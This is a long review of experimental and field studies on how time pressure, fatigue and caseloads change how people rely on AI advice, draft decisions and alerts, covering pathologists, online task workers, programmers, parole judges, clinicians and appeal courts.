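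Rosbach and colleagues put more emphasis on severity, because the average error in these cases grew from 19.4 to 27.8 points. They did not report a significance test. Their standard deviations, 17.4 and 20.7 points, imply a p-value of about .19 if every case is independent, but the 38 cases come from 28 experts and 20 images, so some share an expert or an image. The difference totals about 159 points across 19 cases, so three or four very bad estimates could account for it.

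Rosbach and colleagues suggest that severity grew because hurried experts moved further toward the AI's wrong figures. They infer this from the rise in reliance across all the estimates, but noisier first estimates could explain part of that rise.

Rosbach and colleagues have published the anonymized data and their analysis code, so anyone could examine this further. A useful check would be to count how often a correct first answer became wrong when the AI was right. The AI can hardly have caused those errors, so their number would suggest how many negative consultations to expect from the pathologists' inconsistency alone.

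The countdown is another limitation. The researchers point out that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit for each one.

### Experience and confidence

More experienced participants had lower reliance scores. The score fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience categories, from under 5 years to over 15, so the most experienced group scored about 0.18 lower than the least experienced. That is three times the difference the countdown made, although only two participants had under five years' experience. Experienced pathologists may trust themselves more, or their estimates may vary less from one look to the next, which would also lower the score. The researchers did not test whether the countdown affected experienced participants less than the others, which an office would need to know before giving its most urgent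 files to its most senior staff.

Relying less on the AI is not always an advantage, either, since the AI was closer to the truth more often than not. Experience doesn't reliably protect people from an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read mammograms with incorrect AI suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the median share of cancers readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed them. Readers also spent less time looking at those cancers. The tumor-cell task could not produce this kind of omission error, because the AI gave a figure for every image.

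Experts who were more confident in their estimates when working alone relied slightly less on the AI, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point confidence scale (p = .050). Those who were more confident when working with the AI relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. The second result may mean that confidence makes people careless, or that agreeing with the AI makes them more confident.

The countdown hardly affected the pathologists' confidence. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) report an average of 3.65 without it and 3.63 with it. If hurried pathologists had been asked to flag the estimates they felt unsure about, they would probably not have flagged many more than usual.

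### When the AI makes the same mistake

The 2024 paper is mainly about confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what a person already believes. Suppose the true figure is 30%, the pathologist thinks it is 45% and the AI's figure is 50%. She may take the AI's answer as confirmation of her own, although both are wrong. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation and expected the countdown to make it worse. In earlier research, criminal investigators under time pressure had relied more on their existing beliefs than on outside information.

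Rosbach and colleagues looked at 216 estimates in which the expert's first answer, the AI's figure and the final answer were all too high or all too low, and the final answer was more than five points off. For each extra point between the first answer and the AI's figure, the final answer was 0.61 points further from the AI's figure. The increase was 0.65 points without the countdown and 0.56 with it. They concluded that time pressure seemed to weaken confirmation bias, possibly because automation bias took over.

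The slope doesn't isolate confirmation bias, though. An expert who always moves 40% of the way toward the AI's estimate leaves 60% of the gap, so her slope is 0.6 however far apart the two estimates were. A fall from 0.65 to 0.56 means that experts moved 44% of the way instead of 35%. This is the same rise in reliance expressed differently, and noisier first estimates could affect it in the same way. The standard errors also imply that the difference could be due to chance (p is about .16).

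Rosbach and colleagues recognized that a constant weight would produce such a slope, so they ran a second test. The regression weight on the AI was 0.60 when its figure was within 15 points of the first estimate and 0.43 when it was further away. Confirmation bias would produce this difference, but the first weight has a standard error of 0.17, so the two may not really differ. They also did not run this test separately with and without the countdown, so whether time pressure strengthens or weakens confirmation bias is still unknown. The paper's rise in reliance, from 0.49 to 0.55, comes from the same 28 people as the 2026 result, so it is not a replication.

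## AI recommendations and chatbots under a time limit

The pathologists saw the image and the AI's figure together, so a single countdown covered looking, thinking and deciding. Other researchers have tried several time limits or limited only one stage of the decision, and some have given people a chatbot they could consult or ignore. Most participants in these studies were online workers with no special training in the task.

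### More time to disagree

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether school students would pass a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, along with an AI's prediction. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate, although only 58% of its predictions in the test were right. Each participant had 10 seconds per student in one part of the test, and 15, 20 and 25 seconds in the others.

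The researchers reversed the AI's correct predictions for 8 of the 36 students, choosing cases that participants could probably judge for themselves. Participants rejected these planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The rejection rate rose by about one percentage point for each extra second (95% interval 0.1 to 1.8).

The time hypothesis for arbitrary numbers predicts the same result, but here the extra seconds also let people read more of the evidence. Some of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to the AI, and the experiment had no group that worked without it for comparison.

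More time helped people only with the planted errors. For the other 28 students, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time under every time limit. The AI was wrong about seven of those students, so even if every disagreement was about one of those seven, people caught at most about 40% of its mistakes.

In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues tried to give people extra time where they most needed it. The AI saw only seven of the ten facts, so participants sometimes knew something important that it didn't. The most revealing cases are those in which the AI had low confidence in its prediction and was wrong:

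| Group | Time per student in these cases | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same limit for every student | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, limit set at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |
| AI, longer limit when its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| As above, with its confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Extra time alone had almost no effect. People were more accurate when they also saw that the AI's confidence was low (p = .003), but still far less accurate than people who had no AI. We can't tell whether they needed the extra time, because no group saw the AI's confidence without also getting extra time.

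When the AI's confidence was high, people in the fourth group had only 10 seconds and agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% for people who had 17.5 seconds. The usual hypothesis is that people agree more often when they have less time. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people in the fourth group underestimated the AI because they got long time limits only for the doubtful cases. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in all five groups.

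### Time before the advice and time after it

The face-matching experiment limited only the time before the advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) also varied the time after it. Participants gave a first answer to a spatial puzzle or a counting problem, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The effect of having less time before the suggestion depended on the task, but people with less time for the final decision were less likely to follow the AI.

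Limiting the time to study a problem and limiting the time to consider advice can have opposite effects. Someone who has only glanced at the problem has a weak first answer, which gives her more reason to switch. Someone who has had a proper look at the problem but has only a few seconds to consider the advice can't work out whether it is better than her own answer. She keeps her answer because she can already submit it and changing it takes effort.

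This suggests that a deadline favors whichever answer is already in place. An official who has written her own decision will probably keep it if a colleague's opinion arrives five minutes before the deadline. If she instead starts from a draft refusal with five minutes left, leaving things as they are means signing the draft. Cao and colleagues tested only people who answered before seeing a suggestion, but another experiment compared answering first with seeing the suggestion first.

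In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had people choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one that earned half marks 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation at once, and others only after giving their own answer. Those under time pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another for the suggested 60 seconds per alien, which they could exceed.

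The researchers defined over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people adopted. In their first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with clocks in every other block. When recommendations were shown immediately, over-reliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .13). People who had worked against the clock kept nearly the same pace after it disappeared, which made the effect of the clocks harder to measure. If officials do the same, they may not start checking more carefully as soon as a backlog is cleared.

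In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without the clocks:

| | No clocks | Clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the AI | 66% | 51% |
| Score, AI shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Score, AI shown after own answer | 79% | 76% |
| Over-reliance, AI shown first | 41% | 59% |
| Over-reliance, AI shown after own answer | 36% | 44% |
| Time per alien, AI shown first | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
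| Time per alien, AI shown after own answer | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |

When people saw the AI's recommendation before answering, the time limits raised over-reliance by 18 points (p = .008). When they answered first, the increase was only 8 points. This fits the idea that people under a deadline tend to keep the answer already in place. The limits applied both before and after people saw the recommendation, so the effects of the two may have partly canceled out.

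People copied more of the AI's mistakes under time pressure, but they also benefited more from having the AI. When the AI's recommendation came first, it raised their scores by 11 points without the clocks and by 23 points with them. They treated aliens nearly twice as fast under the clocks and lost only 3 points of accuracy. About half of the AI's mistakes were recommendations of a second-best medicine. Accepting one of those and moving on can be sensible for someone told to treat as many patients as possible.

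Some people over-relied much more than others, and their behavior in the first half of the session predicted their behavior in the second. Swaroop and colleagues compared these groups among participants who received a mixture of the two kinds of help. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the heavier over-reliers scored 55% when the AI's help came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster when the AI's help came first. Requiring everyone to write down their own answer first would therefore help some people and only slow others down. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify the heavier over-reliers, so an employer would have to look at people's work to find them.

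### A chatbot that people can consult or ignore

Participants in these experiments received the advice whether or not they wanted it. In Study 2 of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), however, 485 people solved seven reasoning puzzles and could choose to ask a chatbot for help on all but one. The puzzles had tempting wrong answers. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost £1.10 together, and the notebook costs £1 more than the pen. Many people answer that the pen costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

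When participants asked the chatbot about a puzzle, it gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Of the participants, 228 had a 30-second countdown for each puzzle and the other 257 had no time limit.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the puzzle that had no chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Consulted the chatbot when available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
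| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Frequent users' accuracy when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users' accuracy when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

(Frequent users are the 315 people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.)

People under the time limit followed fewer of the chatbot's right answers, although the limit's effects on following right and wrong answers did not differ significantly (p = .102). They did not consult the chatbot more often or follow more of its wrong answers, yet frequent users got fewer puzzles right when it was wrong. People who reject a wrong answer still have to find the right one, and 30 seconds left little time for that.

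The figures for how often participants followed the chatbot are hard to interpret, partly because Shaw and Nave counted timeouts as errors. Someone who consults the chatbot but runs out of time before answering hasn't followed it, so timeouts could hide a small rise in deference. If one in ten of the hurried participants' consultations ended this way, they would have followed the chatbot in about 80% of the answers they submitted when it was wrong, slightly more than people without a limit, and in about 75% when it was right.

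The results could also hide a fall in reliance under the time limit, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own, especially in a hurry. A participant who ignores the chatbot's reply and writes down her first hunch counts as having followed it if the two match.

A more informative measure is the gap between people's accuracy when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. For frequent users, the gap was 59.6 points without a time limit and 59.2 with one, so the chatbot's answer affected their accuracy about as much in both conditions. Frequent users chose to consult the chatbot, so the two groups may not be perfectly comparable, but an analysis of all participants also found no sign that the limit changed this effect (p = .94).

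Shaw and Nave report, in an analysis pooling their three studies, that time pressure increased "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. When people consulted the chatbot on a puzzle and it was wrong, the odds that they followed it, rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle, were about three times as high under time pressure (p = .044).

That sounds like a large rise in deference, but their percentages suggest otherwise. Without pressure, people followed the wrong answer on roughly 76% of these puzzles and rejected it and found the right one on 18%, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Under pressure, the figures were about 80% and 6%, or 13 to 1. If people had still followed it only 76% of the time, the ratio would have been 12 to 1. Almost all of the increase came from people who rejected the chatbot's answer but then failed to solve the puzzle. (The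 80% is higher than the 72.3% in the table, perhaps because the pooled analysis left out timeouts.)

An official who doubts a draft but has no time to work out the right decision may have to either sign it or miss her target. This puts her in a worse position than these participants, who could at least type a different number.

### Rewards and feedback

People who use a chatbot may not notice that it is misleading them. In Shaw and Nave's first study of 359 people, participants with access to a chatbot were about 12 points more confident in their answers, on a 100-point scale, than those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

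In Study 3, an attempt to make people more careful, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They were better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones than people without rewards or feedback. They rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other group, and followed its right answers slightly more often, at 92.2% compared with 87.6%.

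Part of the improvement probably came from people trying harder. Rewards and feedback also raised accuracy on the puzzle without a chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Frequent users still depended heavily on what the chatbot told them. The gap in their accuracy between puzzles on which it was right and those on which it was wrong shrank only from about 50 points to 44.

The study can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Bonuses alone had mixed results in the earlier experiments. Immediate feedback lets people discover how often the chatbot is wrong, which money alone can't do.

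Officials seldom get feedback like this. An official who signs a wrong refusal may learn of the mistake months later, if the claimant appeals, and one who wrongly approves a claim may never find out. An employer could give similar feedback by mixing in drafts with known errors and telling officials at once whether they had caught them. Study 3 had no time limit, so it is unknown whether this would work for people in a hurry.

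*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) describes a trial that could help isolate the effect of money. The researchers plan to have 400 people count objects in pictures with help from an AI that is right two thirds of the time. Participants will earn 25 cents for each correct answer and lose 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for each wrong one, depending on their group. The software will record separately whether they look at the AI's answer and whether they click to fill it in.

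The trial was due to finish on October 7, 2026, but its registry entry lists no results. Despite its title, the trial can't show the effect of time pressure, because all participants have the same time limit. Someone who always copied the AI would earn about 4 cents per picture on average even with the largest penalty, so rejecting more of the AI's answers won't necessarily mean making better decisions.

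### Handing over the work

A puzzle has one answer, which a person either adopts or doesn't. Longer work offers many more ways to rely on an AI. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, paid 40 freelance programmers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Software recorded their screens, clicks and keystrokes, and a language model turned each recording into a list of steps. For every step that involved an AI, the model then estimated what an average programmer would have had to do without one. The score is

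offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m,

where n is the number of steps the programmer took and m is the estimated number without AI. In an example on the *Offloading Score* website, a programmer accepts an AI's changes to make a game fit a phone screen, which replaces nine steps of editing and testing. That moment alone saves 8 of 9 steps, or 89%. Now suppose that a whole session has 100 steps, and 10 of them are like this one. Without AI, those 10 would have become 90, for a total of 180, and the score would be 80 ÷ 180, or 0.44.

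Programmers with one hour had an average score of 0.451, compared with 0.308 for those with four hours (p = .018). Two common measures of reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. The share of AI-written code that ended up in the program was 15.2% with one hour and 5.2% with four (p = .072), and ratings of mental load were almost the same (p = .881). Since the share of code was nearly three times as high under pressure, that difference seems to have missed significance mainly because each group had only 20 people.

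A simple count of the steps that involved an AI did nearly as well as the new score. The programmers involved an AI in 16.4% of their steps when they had one hour and 9.7% when they had four (p = .03). The reported averages imply that each of those steps saved about five steps of human work under the one-hour limit and slightly fewer under the four-hour limit. By this rough calculation, people under pressure mostly used the AI more often and did not give it much more work each time.

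The study provides only limited support for the usual hypothesis that pressure increases reliance. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed this, citing the experiments on faces, pathologists and aliens among others. They then treated the higher scores under pressure as evidence that their measure worked, so those scores can't also be independent proof of the hypothesis. The simple count of steps is better evidence because it doesn't depend on guesses about how people would have worked without AI. Hurried programmers also reused the AI's output unchanged more often (25.6% of labeled interactions, compared with 11.9%) and rejected it less often (15.6%, compared with 22.8%).

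None of this shows that they let more errors through, because the researchers didn't count wrong suggestions. The researchers did ask participants ten questions about how their own programs worked. People who offloaded more knew slightly less, but the correlation was only −0.145. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded a group who had offloaded a lot and still understood their programs well. Some of that group had used the AI to learn how to build things they couldn't have built alone. Excluding people who don't fit a pattern will always make it look stronger, so −0.145 is the safer figure.

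### Reading first or asking first

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes the experiment most like an official's work with a forty-page file. This experiment had no wrong suggestions either, but it varied when people could get help. The 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept money from a company that had polluted the town's water, in exchange for ending the lawsuits against it. They had seven documents of varying quality, including a government brochure and a campaign leaflet, and had to write an essay explaining their decision.

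Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to work on an essay. A chatbot that had all the documents was available to some during the first third of that time, to some during the last third, to some throughout and to some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for errors, made-up information and repetition.

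| Average essay score | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in the first third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Chatbot throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Chatbot in the last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| No chatbot | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays of any group when they had 10 minutes, but the worst when they had 30. The effect of the chatbot's timing depended on how long people had (p < .001). With 10 minutes, having the chatbot from the start was significantly better than getting it late, but not significantly better than having no chatbot. None of the differences between essay scores with 30 minutes was significant by itself.

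The extra 20 minutes raised scores by 3 to 4 points for people who began by working alone, but by only about 1 point for those who had the chatbot from the start. Zhi and colleagues also found that, with more time, people who started alone included about two more arguments per essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies, while the others added almost none. Even people who lost the chatbot after 10 minutes and then worked alone for 20 gained little from the extra time. This resembles the result for school students, who still followed the AI's mistakes when they had more time unless they also saw that its confidence was low.

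When people had 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late wrote as many arguments as those without it, but their essays were less one-sided. Some who had argued only against the offer asked the chatbot for the case on each side, then added points in favor of the offer. When people had 10 minutes, many got the chatbot too late to use it well.

Officials might therefore do best to start with a summary if they have only 10 minutes for a file, and to read the file first if they have 30. That advice depends on the summary being accurate, as the chatbot's answers were when the researchers tested it. Participants with 10 minutes recalled the main points of only about two of the seven documents, whether or not they had the chatbot. If it had misreported one of the others, most of them would have remembered nothing that contradicted it. With 30 minutes, people without the chatbot remembered about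 three documents, while those who had it throughout remembered only two.

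## Tired deciders and repeated alerts

A tired official might sign whatever draft is in front of her, fall back on a default (the outcome that stands if nobody decides otherwise), or stop paying attention to suggestions altogether.

### Parole rulings between meals

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. Most were on parole requests, and the rest were on smaller requests, such as removing a tracking device. A judge ruled on about 23 cases a day, spending roughly six minutes on each, and breaks for a snack and lunch split the day into three sessions.

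Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. The share returned to about 65% after the meal. The near-zero figure comes from the few sessions that lasted longest. If one counts only 80% of the cases in each session, the fall is about 45 percentage points.

Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions drain a judge's mental resources, and that a drained judge leaves things as they are. Refusing was also less work, since refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and approvals 7.4, and the written ruling for a refusal was about half as long. Nearly half of the "refusals" were postponements, which kept the prisoner where he was for about another month. The researchers did not measure fatigue, and because judges ate during every break, they could not separate the effect of food from that of rest.

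In this study, refusal was a default rather than a suggestion, since nobody gave the judges a draft refusal to sign. A criminologist and a social worker advised the judge, but the researchers did not compare the rulings with that advice. The study therefore can't show whether tired judges rely more on suggestions.

The cases that the researchers left out are more relevant to reliance on suggestions. About five times a day, the prosecution and the defense had already reached an agreement that only needed the judge's approval, and judges approved every one. This doesn't prove that they failed to check, because an agreement that satisfies both sides is probably sound. It also can't show whether fatigue makes approval more likely, because a rate of 100% can't rise. But judges who refused nearly everything else late in a session evidently still approved these agreements.

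### Lawyers and lunch breaks

In *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), Weinshall-Margel and Shapard argued that the order of cases was not random. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. These prisoners are less likely to get parole, so approvals would fall during a session even if judges never tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that approvals still fell when they took lawyers into account. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016), Glöckner points out that Danziger and colleagues did not report whether the fall was still as large.

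Glöckner also thought the effect was suspiciously large. He estimates it at almost two standard deviations, whereas 23 laboratories that jointly tested mental depletion on 2,142 people found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

Glöckner's own explanation is that judges avoid starting long cases just before a break. Suppose a judge wants lunch in five minutes and won't start a case that she expects to take longer. In Glöckner's simulation, 46% of the cases that deserve refusal would fit into five minutes, compared with 12% of those that deserve approval. If 36% of all cases deserve approval, only about 13% of the cases short enough to start will end in approval. The longer cases wait until after lunch, which raises the approval rate at the start of the next session. This pattern appears even though the judge decides every case correctly.

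The simulated fall in approvals was nearly as steep as the real one, although it started from about 45% instead of 65%. However, the simulation requires the judge to guess how long the next case will take, and the Israeli judges received the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. Without this foresight, the simulation still produced a fall of about 15 points, partly because the original analysis dropped the last 5% of cases in each session. Approvals tend to take longer, so they are more likely to run up against the end of a session, and dropping those cases removed too many of them. Glöckner estimates that time planning could account for 15 to 45 points of the fall. He accepts that time planning can't easily explain why approvals were so high first thing in the morning.

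### New rulings from the same setting

Two of the original researchers have since helped collect more data. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analyzed 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. Approval rates again fell during a session, but only from about 60% to about 30%. After adjustment for the prisoner's record and other details, each later place in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

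Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that prisoners with lawyers tended to come early. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than later prisoners. Prisoners with lawyers were 18 points more likely to get parole, so lawyers would explain a gap of only about 3 points between the early cases and the rest. Parole rates also fell over a session both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without. Glöckner's explanation implies that sessions should open with unusually long cases, but Meier and colleagues found that case length hardly changed with position in the session.

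Prisoners whom the judge heard later were also more likely to be back in prison by 2013, by about one percentage point for each place later in the order. Meier and colleagues conclude that early release helps keep people out of prison, which would mean that many of the late refusals were bad decisions. But the same pattern would appear if the later prisoners were riskier in ways their files didn't record. The size of the estimate gives some reason to suspect this, because it implies that parole cut a borderline prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points, when only 42% of all the prisoners returned. The margin of error is wide, though, and the researchers calculate that unrecorded differences would have to matter over three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the results away.

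Even if fatigue caused the fall, it may not have worked as Danziger and colleagues supposed. If granting parole is more draining than refusing it, a judge who has granted several requests should be more likely to refuse the next one. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, reanalyzed the original rulings and found the reverse. The odds of approval fell by about a third for each case a judge had already heard in a session, but rose by about 40% for each approval among those cases.

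Some of that second effect probably comes from differences between judges, because it roughly halved when Daljord and colleagues allowed for each judge tiring at a different rate. Even then, only one of the eight judges fully fitted the theory, and two clearly contradicted it. A simpler kind of tiredness, in which every decision is draining whatever the outcome, could still explain the fall.

Prisoners' chances probably got worse as a session went on, though by much less than 65 points. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but these data can't establish it.

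### Nurses at the end of a shift

Other researchers have reported that doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioids later in the day. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, class these as drugs that take less effort to prescribe, so the easy choice here is to prescribe, whereas for the parole judges it was to refuse parole. This flexibility is a weakness of the research, because someone can usually find a reason to call a tired person's choice the easy one, whatever it was.

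Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, a study for which they registered their predictions in advance. They studied nurses on a Swedish telephone service who rate how urgently each caller needs care, on a five-level scale. Calls at any given moment are assigned to nurses essentially by chance, and the morning and afternoon shifts overlap, so a nurse who has worked for hours and one who has just arrived take calls from the same mix of patients. The researchers compared these nurses, and also compared calls before and after breaks.

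The researchers expected tired nurses to choose their own most common rating more often and to rate callers as more urgent to be safe, but neither happened. In every main test, the data were over 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. An earlier study had found that urgency ratings rose with the time since a nurse's last break, but the random calls and registered predictions make the newer result more convincing.

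Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't settle what happens in other jobs. A nurse has to listen to the caller whichever rating she gives, so falling back on her usual one may save her little work. She also has no draft to approve.

### Reminders that doctors dismiss

Overload can also make people reject suggestions. Software may remind doctors that a patient is due a vaccination or warn them that two drugs interact. When clinicians see so many of these messages that they stop responding, researchers call it alert fatigue.

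Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts.

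The researchers split the clinicians at the median on several measures and compared how many reminders each half accepted:

| | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Patients per year | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% |

(A repeat is a reminder that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.)

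After adjustment for other differences, each additional reminder per visit lowered the likelihood of accepting any one of them by 30%, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats lowered it by 10%. At the first rate, a clinician who gets four reminders per visit would accept slightly fewer in total than one who gets three, because 4 × 0.7 is 2.8. The number of visits made no difference. Clinicians also did not gradually stop responding to six newly introduced reminders, as they would have if familiarity alone were the problem.

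These are comparisons between clinicians, and ignoring reminders could partly cause the repeats, since a doctor who ignores a reminder about a flu vaccination will presumably see it again at the patient's next visit. The finding about visits is weak evidence that busy doctors respond as well as others, because a part-time doctor with few visits a year may be just as rushed on the days she works. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders, which counts against overload as a simple explanation.

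Ancker and colleagues did not judge whether each dismissal was a mistake, and earlier research suggests that many are justified. But ignoring alerts can be dangerous. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse.

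### The response that takes least effort

A clinician can dismiss a reminder with a click, but accepting it may mean ordering a test or discussing a vaccination with the patient. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and not wanting to deal with an unrelated alert first. With a draft decision, accepting is easier than rejecting. Late in the afternoon, an official might save herself work both by dismissing a reminder to check a claimant's address and by signing a draft refusal that is wrong.

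This suggests that overloaded people favor whichever response takes the least effort. For the parole judges, that meant refusing or postponing when they had no draft, and approving when they had a finished agreement. The medical students who obeyed false alerts also fit this pattern, since leaving out a drug is quicker than reading about it. If an office requires written reasons only for refusals, its tired officials might approve too much.

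Like decision fatigue, the principle is open to the objection that it can explain any result afterwards. Researchers can avoid this by timing each response before they look at the decisions. Timing is imperfect, though, because the parole judges may have taken longer over approvals only because the deserving cases were more complicated. Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing who had to type in a correction, but they did not vary how busy people were, so they could not test whether overload makes people more likely to choose the easier response.

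Expectations also affect how much people rely on suggestions. Andersson and colleagues borrow a theory from economics in which people who find information harder to process rely more on what they already believe. A doctor who has seen many useless alerts expects the next one to be useless, and an official who receives drafts that are usually right expects the next one to be right. Acting on these expectations is also easier, since the doctor can dismiss the alert and the official can sign the draft, so it is hard to tell whether effort or expectation matters more. The two would have opposite effects in an office where drafts were easy to sign but officials knew they were often wrong.

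### Fifty biographies in a row

Experiments on AI advice often ask people to make dozens of similar decisions in a row, which might make them careless. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 47 people, who read 50 short biographies and picked each person's occupation from five options. An AI's answer appeared above each biography, and one answer in every block of five biographies was wrong. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others waited at least an hour between blocks.

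People spent less and less time on each biography. The share who accepted the AI's wrong answer generally rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points between the first block and the last. Splitting the work into separate sessions made no clear difference, although over-reliance did not rise among people who worked that way and saw no explanations of the AI's answers. That exception may be due to chance, because there were so few participants. Zhang and Reicherts later appear to have cited this experiment as showing that over-reliance grows even with brief, spread-out use, but its results were more mixed.

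Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open. The separate sessions may have been tiring, since participants complained about how many there were. People may also come to trust an AI more as they use it. Practice could also explain why participants got faster. No group worked without the AI, so we can't tell whether people's own judgment also got worse.

A long series of cases may therefore make participants look more reliant on suggestions than they would be on a single decision. But the length of the series alone can't explain why hurried people differ from unhurried people who saw the same number of cases. High-volume adjudicators also see long runs of similar cases on an ordinary day, so their employers need to know about any carelessness these runs cause. However, the biographies took only about 23 minutes, while an official may do her job for years.

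## Appeal courts and patent examiners when cases pile up

Experimenters can hurry people for twenty minutes, but they can't give them the years-long backlogs that governments sometimes create. If the extra work is unrelated to the decisions under study, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control determine who comes under pressure. The officials in the studies below had no automated advice, but most of them started from another person's finished decision, or from a claim they were legally required to accept unless they found a reason not to.

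### A flood of immigration appeals

In the United States, someone who loses a civil case in a federal district court can appeal to a regional court of appeals, or circuit. The district court's ruling is the suggestion, which the appeal judges accept by affirming or reject by reversing. Some judges had long suspected that heavy caseloads make appeal courts affirm more often, and Huang (2011) tested this in *Lightened Scrutiny*.

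In 2002, the Justice Department began rushing through a backlog of immigration appeals, and many people who lost appealed to the federal circuit courts. Most of these cases went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. Caseloads rose by more than 40% in those two circuits and changed much less in the others. Huang studied civil appeals, such as employment or copyright disputes, and left out the immigration cases. The civil appeals were connected to the surge only because the same courts handled them. Immigration appeals skip the district courts, so the surge could not have rushed the judges who made the original civil rulings.

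Huang counted a case as reversed if the appeal court undid any part of the ruling or sent the case back. From 1999 to 2001, this happened in about 10% of civil appeals in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. He estimates that three years of the surge lowered both rates by about 4 percentage points, while rates in the other circuits stayed fairly flat. Relative to the 1999 to 2001 rates, that is a drop of nearly 40% in the Second Circuit and about 30% in the Ninth.

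| Change in reversal rate, in percentage points | Second Circuit | Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All civil appeals | −3.8 | −3.9 to −4.2 |
| Only cases where everyone had a lawyer | −4.8 to −5.1 | −4.5 to −4.7 |
| As above, without the federal government | −6.0 to −6.7 | −3.6 to −4.0 |

(The ranges come from two assumptions about how soon the surge affected the courts.)

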